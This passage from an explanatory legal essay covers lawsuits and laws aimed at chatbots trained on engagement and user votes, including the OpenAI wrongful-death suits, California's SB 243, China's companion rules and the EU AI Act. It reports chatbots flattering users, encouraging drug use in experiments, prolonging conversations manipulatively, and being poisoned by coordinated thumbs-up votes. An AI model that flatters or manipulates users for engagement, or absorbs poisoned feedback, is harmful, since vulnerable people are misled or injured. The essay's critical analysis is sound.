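| 41 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | OpenAI should have warned the police | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
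| Suits over the Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped or failed to recognise an attacker | OpenAI has again asked for dismissal |

Engagement is not central to all of these cases. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the plaintiffs say that two OpenAI employees judged the attacker's conversations a credible threat and recommended contacting the police. OpenAI replies that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a police referral. It adds that use of the attacker's account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack, which does not suggest growing dependence on the chatbot.

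The rulings reported in 2026 were mostly procedural. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, finding that related state cases would not resolve all of its claims (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported a new request for dismissal in the Florida shooting cases on 25 November. The next hearing in the Tumbler Ridge cases, on 17 December, concerns whether to move them to Canada and whether to unseal records.

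### What the plaintiffs borrow from social media cases

For years, Section 230 generally protected social networks from lawsuits over harmful posts by their users. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore turned to the companies' own design choices, such as endless feeds and notifications. In 2021, after a fatal high-speed crash, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Because the claim concerned Snap's own filter, the court did not have to treat the company as the publisher of anyone's post.

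The strategy has since produced results. In March 2026, state-court verdicts in New Mexico and California held prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). In August, Meta reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark settlement with state attorneys general. These outcomes give the chatbot cases momentum but set no binding precedent. A verdict about one product does not decide whether another product harmed someone else, and a settlement resolves claims without a court ruling on them.

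The chatbot suits follow the earlier social media suits in pairing state consumer-law cases with coordinated private ones, and in their theory that a company sacrificed children's welfare for engagement. Some of the same lawyers are involved. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021 over young people's use of social networks, helped bring both Garcia and the coordinated California cases.

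Chatbots differ from social networks in some ways that favour OpenAI. An endless feed works the same way whatever the posts contain, so a court can judge the feed without judging anyone's words. A chatbot's sycophancy is in its words, which makes a free-speech defence more plausible. The financial motive is also less direct, because a social network sells more advertising when people stay longer, while each extra message from a subscriber adds to a chatbot company's computing costs. OpenAI's internal target for daily active users in October 2025 shows that it still wants frequent users, but a plaintiff would have to explain why.

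Other differences favour the plaintiffs. Section 230 protects OpenAI less than it protects Meta, because OpenAI's model wrote the harmful text. The chat logs also record exactly what the chatbot told each person, whereas the effect of one social media post among thousands is hard to isolate. Courts can order companies to hand over the logs quickly. In a stalking case in April 2026, a judge gave OpenAI about a week to provide them, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

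### What a plaintiff must prove about the metric

A chat log shows what a chatbot said but not why, and a claim of design defect may not need to establish the reason. A driver injured when a car's brakes fail does not have to explain the factory's management targets. Similarly, a family could argue that a chatbot that endorses a suicidal person's despair is defective, whatever caused it to do so.

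Proof about the reward signal would still help plaintiffs, because it would show that the defect is in the company's design and not just in a message. It could also show that a safer design was available. OpenAI's records presumably include the weight on each reward and the results of tests with other weights. Meta's comparison of three weights on hearts is an example of this kind of evidence.

The plaintiff would also have to link the metric to the harmful answer. Experts could, for example, replay 1,000 conversations with people at risk on two versions of a model that differ only in whether training used votes.

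| | Harmful replies without votes | Harmful replies with votes | Share due to votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| Weak effect | 300 | 400 | 25% |

Civil courts generally decide based on what is more likely than not. A given harmful reply probably would have occurred without the votes unless their effect was strong. Experts reason in a similar way when they testify about whether a chemical caused a particular person's cancer. Even a strong effect would leave open whether the reply caused the death.

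Only OpenAI has the old models and training data needed to run this test properly. Plaintiffs can ask for them in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Chambers notes that discovery can cover design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments, and can be expensive even for a company that eventually wins.

A case filed in October 2026 takes a simpler approach to proving that a safer design was possible. A woman with epilepsy died after ChatGPT allegedly coached her to stop taking her medicine. Her parents point out that users cannot override the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but that its rule on regulated medical advice is weaker. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their argument that OpenAI could have made the medical rule equally firm. The argument is clever because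 it relies on a public document, though a strict ban could also block useful answers about medicines. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

To prove failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that OpenAI knew or could have known that training on approval encourages sycophancy. The best evidence would be internal test results and staff messages from before the injury. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the claim that users would not notice the danger themselves. The plaintiff would find it harder to show that a warning would have changed anything. A notice that "ChatGPT may agree with you too readily" might do little for a desperate teenager, though it might have alerted his parents. Garcia's warning claim survived the motion to dismiss, but the case settled, so no jury will decide it.

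In a negligence case, the company's decision process is central. A plaintiff harmed by the April 2025 update could point to the expert testers' doubts and the lack of a sycophancy test. Since Anthropic already had such a test, a jury could reasonably conclude that a careful company would have used one. Evidence that managers knew of a serious danger and released the model to gain users could also support punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The staff's Slack messages would be far more valuable evidence than anonymous accounts of them.

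The states have the easiest task on causation and may not need to analyse the training at all, because they can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the October suits accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. An internal memo setting an engagement target would matter most if the company had publicly denied having such a target.

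OpenAI's public statements are more careful than that. In August 2025 it said that it did not measure success by time spent, but that it did watch whether people came back. Its later target for daily users therefore looks bad but does not plainly contradict the statement. OpenAI's May 2025 explanation also makes it harder to argue that the company concealed its use of votes after that date. The states will have a stronger case if they can find a specific safety claim that OpenAI's own tests had already contradicted.

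## Laws on engagement and manipulation by chatbots

Courts decide whether a company must pay for harm that has already happened. Legislators can act earlier by restricting what a company aims for when it designs a chatbot or how the chatbot treats its users. They can also make it easier for injured people to claim compensation.

| Law | What it regulates | Who bears the duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
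| China's Interim Measures (July 2026) | Goals, design and behaviour | Providers; app stores must check them | Government agencies |
| California's SB 243 (January 2026) | Disclosure and replies about suicide | Operators of companion chatbots | Injured users, in court |
| New York's companion law (November 2025) | Much the same | Operators of companion chatbots | The attorney general |
| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (February 2025) | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Providers, and organisations that use the system | National authorities |
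| The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (December 2026) | Injury caused by a defective product | Manufacturers, and importers of foreign products | Injured people, in court |

### Dependence as a forbidden goal

China's internet regulator and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures in April 2026. The measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence, according to the Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). None of the other laws in the table regulates a company's goals so directly.

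The Measures forbid providers from aiming to make users dependent, but that aim is hard to prove. A regulator would need evidence of the aim itself, and few companies would put it in writing. The Measures do not mention retention, conversation length or any other reward signal. Chai's published target was retention on day 30, and a Chinese provider with the same target could say that it only wanted people to enjoy the app.

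Other articles apply regardless of the company's intent. Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users so excessively that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. In the Japanese translation, a violation appears to require both. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) treats dependence alone as enough. The difference matters for isolated users, who may be the most dependent and have the fewest relationships to damage.

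Article 8 also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their rights. Under Article 19, a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and must not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This seems to rule out the "one more thing" reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Providers must also give users of any age a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

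Providers must also guard against the poisoning of training data, and they generally need a user's separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect that companies which train on conversations unless users opt out may have to change their practice. The consent rule would presumably cover a user's mention of an illness, but it is less clear whether it covers a thumbs-up on the chatbot's reply.

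Providers must file a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the provider handles training data. Just Security points out that dependence is not a separate category. A provider could therefore file a complete assessment without finding out how many of its users are dependent.

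The largest companies reacted before anyone reported a fine. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its user-made characters on 30 June, and Doubao and Qwen, the two most popular AI apps in China, closed theirs around 15 July after about ten days' notice. Some people lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, and smaller apps continued to operate. The closures show that companies took the Measures seriously, but they don't show whether any company changed what it rewards in training.

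### The clause California dropped

An early draft of California's SB 243, from March 2025, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" and from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the clause as a response to the addictive nature of conversations with these chatbots.

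The rewards in question went to the user and were unrelated to reward signals in training. TechCrunch's *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025) gives the examples of special messages, storylines and rare responses that users can unlock. Slot machines work in a similar way. People keep playing partly because they cannot tell which attempt will pay.

The part about engagement was much broader and would have affected training indirectly. An operator that trained its chatbot to get more replies from users, as Chai did, could hardly claim to have taken reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging them. But the wording might also have covered a chatbot asking a useful follow-up question about a recipe.

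Legislators knew that training was part of the problem. In July 2025, when the clause was still in the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection blamed sycophancy on training that favours pleasant short-term interactions (*Companion chatbots*, 2025). It cited OpenAI's withdrawn update and the study by Williams and colleagues, including a reply in which the chatbot urged a man called Pedro to take methamphetamine. The committee did not mention that Pedro was a simulated user or that the researchers had trained the chatbot on simulated ratings.

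The amendments of 4 September 2025 removed the clause, and the official analyses give no reason. California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) says only that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) lists several other cuts but not this one.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the clause was an unconstitutional restriction on speech. The trade groups' published objections mostly concerned the definition of a companion chatbot, the notices, the audits and private lawsuits. Senator Josh Becker, who co-wrote the bill, told TechCrunch that the amended version avoided requirements that were technically infeasible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing", but he was talking about the whole bill. Free speech and feasibility are both plausible reasons for dropping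 the clause, but neither is confirmed.

The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025. Operators must now:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for them;
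- report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The duties apply to whoever makes the companion platform available in California, including a start-up that builds a companion on another company's model. They do not prevent an operator from training its chatbot to make conversations longer.

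New York's law also requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind both adults and children that they are talking to a computer. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law lists remembering users' preferences to encourage continued engagement as one of the features that define an AI companion, but does not forbid it.

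Oregon and Washington have passed laws that include part of the idea California dropped. According to Just Security, the laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and restrict reward loops and messages in which a chatbot acts as if the user has abandoned it, but these limits apply only to minors.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. One ban covers manipulation, and a case must meet four conditions:

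1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Their objective or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, the system must materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, but it need not use a manipulative technique.

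The word "purposefully" makes it harder to apply the ban on manipulation to behaviour that emerged in training. In the experiments with simulated users, nobody told the chatbot to encourage gambling or drug use. If "purposefully" refers to the company's purpose, a company that only wanted higher ratings could escape the ban. But the article also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble states that the company need not have intended significant harm. In non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission took the broader view that the ban can apply even if no human intended the system to manipulate. It mentioned the gaming of human feedback as one way a system might learn to manipulate people.

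The broader view seems better, because otherwise a company would be safer the less it knew about its own chatbot. The preamble allows for outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee or control, but since those experiments, companies that train on votes can hardly rely on that allowance.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability avoids the problem because it doesn't contain the word "purposefully", but it lists few vulnerabilities. It would probably cover an elderly user or someone with a serious mental illness, but might not cover someone who is merely gullible or lonely. The simulated users whom the chatbot recognised by a favourite colour would qualify only if they also belonged to a listed group.

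The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what engagement training does. When a companion app delays a user's goodbye by 82 seconds, the delay is annoying but would not break Article 5 on its own. Harm can accumulate over months of such delays, though an authority would then have to show that the chatbot caused it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

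### Poisoned votes and the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers injuries caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Liability is strict, as in American design-defect claims, but the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

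Suppose a company sells a chatbot in the EU and retrains it every month on users' votes. Strangers open 40 accounts and give a thumbs-up to every answer that says greyroot, a wild plant invented for this example, is safe to eat. After the next update, the chatbot gives this answer to everyone. A woman eats some greyroot on its advice and spends a week in hospital. A court values her injury at €40,000.

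The company's best argument is that she was harmed by information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old directive. A newspaper column had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The woman could reply that the defect is in the software, which began to produce a dangerous answer after a bad update. Her reply seems stronger, because the directive's inclusion of AI systems would mean little for chatbots if their output never counted as a defect. The courts have not yet decided the point.

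If she gets past that objection, the rest of the directive mostly favours her:

- **Learning.** A court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence is unavailable here, because the defect came from a software update under the company's control.
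- **Third parties.** The strangers' part in the harm does not reduce what the company owes her. Even if a judge thought them mainly to blame, she could claim the whole €40,000 from the company, which could then try to recover money from the strangers.
- **The injured person's fault.** A court may reduce or refuse compensation if she was also at fault. If she had ignored a clear warning to check wild plants with an expert, for example, it might cut her award by 20 per cent, to €32,000.
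- **Undiscoverable defects.** In most member states, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Since *LLM Hypnosis*, this defence looks weak.

The company would hold nearly all the evidence, including the vote records, but a court could order it to disclose them once the woman had made a plausible case. If the company refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link if it was likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

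The woman would have the same claim if the votes had been honest mistakes. If the company had built its chatbot on another firm's model and that model was itself defective, she could sue both firms.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the user in the opening example who lost money on a confident wrong answer would have no claim. Someone who spends too many evenings with a companion app would also have no claim, unless the habit leads to a recognised illness.

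Chatbots already on sale by 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules at first. But according to the new directive's preamble, substantially modifying a chatbot through an update or continued learning counts as putting a new product on the market. Companies that update their chatbots often may therefore come under the directive fairly soon.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

The United States has no federal law of this kind on companion chatbots. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm, and limit use by children. The commission issued the orders under Section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it study an industry without accusing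 anyone of breaking the law.

Nearly a year later, Just Security reported that the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or any enforcement action. Such studies can take years; the commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The answers to the commission's questions could still show whether companies reward conversation length or return visits, but the public has not seen them.

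Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025 over its legal basis for processing personal data and its lack of age checks. The case did not test the laws on manipulation, and no authority appears to have announced a decision against a chatbot under Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

### Objections and replies

Several of the laws depend on vague terms. California's definition of a companion includes the phrase "meet a user's social needs", and the trade group TechNet and its allies asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews would do so. The Assembly committee replied that the phrase comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow and refers to belonging, as in friendship, romance and family. This explains the phrase but doesn't give operators a way to test whether their products fit it.

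China's Measures have the same weakness. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that much would depend on whether the draft covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text exempts work assistants, educational tools and customer service that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, still find its concepts and description of the regulated parties unclear. GPT-4o's devoted users showed how easily a general assistant can become a companion. A definition based on use might work better, such as one covering any service where more than a certain share of conversations are about companionship. Companies can already estimate that share with classifiers.

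Free speech is the most serious objection in the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that courts would apply strict scrutiny to California's abandoned clause, under which the state would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what adults could experience. A limit on rewarding conversation length in training might restrict less speech, because the chatbot could still say anything. But the Garcia ruling left the legal status of such training choices open.

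The article in China's Measures that bans excessive catering to users also bans content that goes against "socialist core values". Other countries could copy the first ban without the second, but a vague ban on pleasing users too much would give any government wide discretion, which is another reason for caution.

Small firms may struggle with the cost of complying. In response to complaints about reporting, the California committee said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detect messages about suicide, but that does not reduce the burden on a start-up that doesn't. TechNet also warned that operators could face lawsuits over trivial faults. At $1,000 per violation, failing to send one reminder to 10,000 minors would in theory cost an operator $10 million. But each minor would have to show an actual injury, which should exclude most trivial claims.

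In China, every provider, however small, must complete an assessment at launch, and must complete further ones if its user numbers reach certain thresholds. Many AI projects also need a separate ethics review. 段 and colleagues point out that small firms can use outside centres for this review, and that some companies may be able to skip part of it if another approval has already covered the ethical questions.

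Regulators also cannot see a chatbot's reward signal by using the product. The versions of Meta AI that said goodbye too often differed from the baseline in a single training weight. An early version of SB 243 required independent audits, but the September amendments replaced them with companies' own reports. In *SB 243*, Haworth (2025) withdrew the campaign group Tech Oversight California's support for the bill, partly for this reason, and warned that it would give parents a false sense of protection.

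Other laws give regulators more access. Chinese providers must audit their algorithms and register them with the authorities. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models must record what a model is "designed to optimise for" and give this record to the AI Office on request. The Act does not specify how detailed the record must be. The AI Office could ask for every reward signal based on users' reactions, the weight of each signal, and test results with and without that signal.
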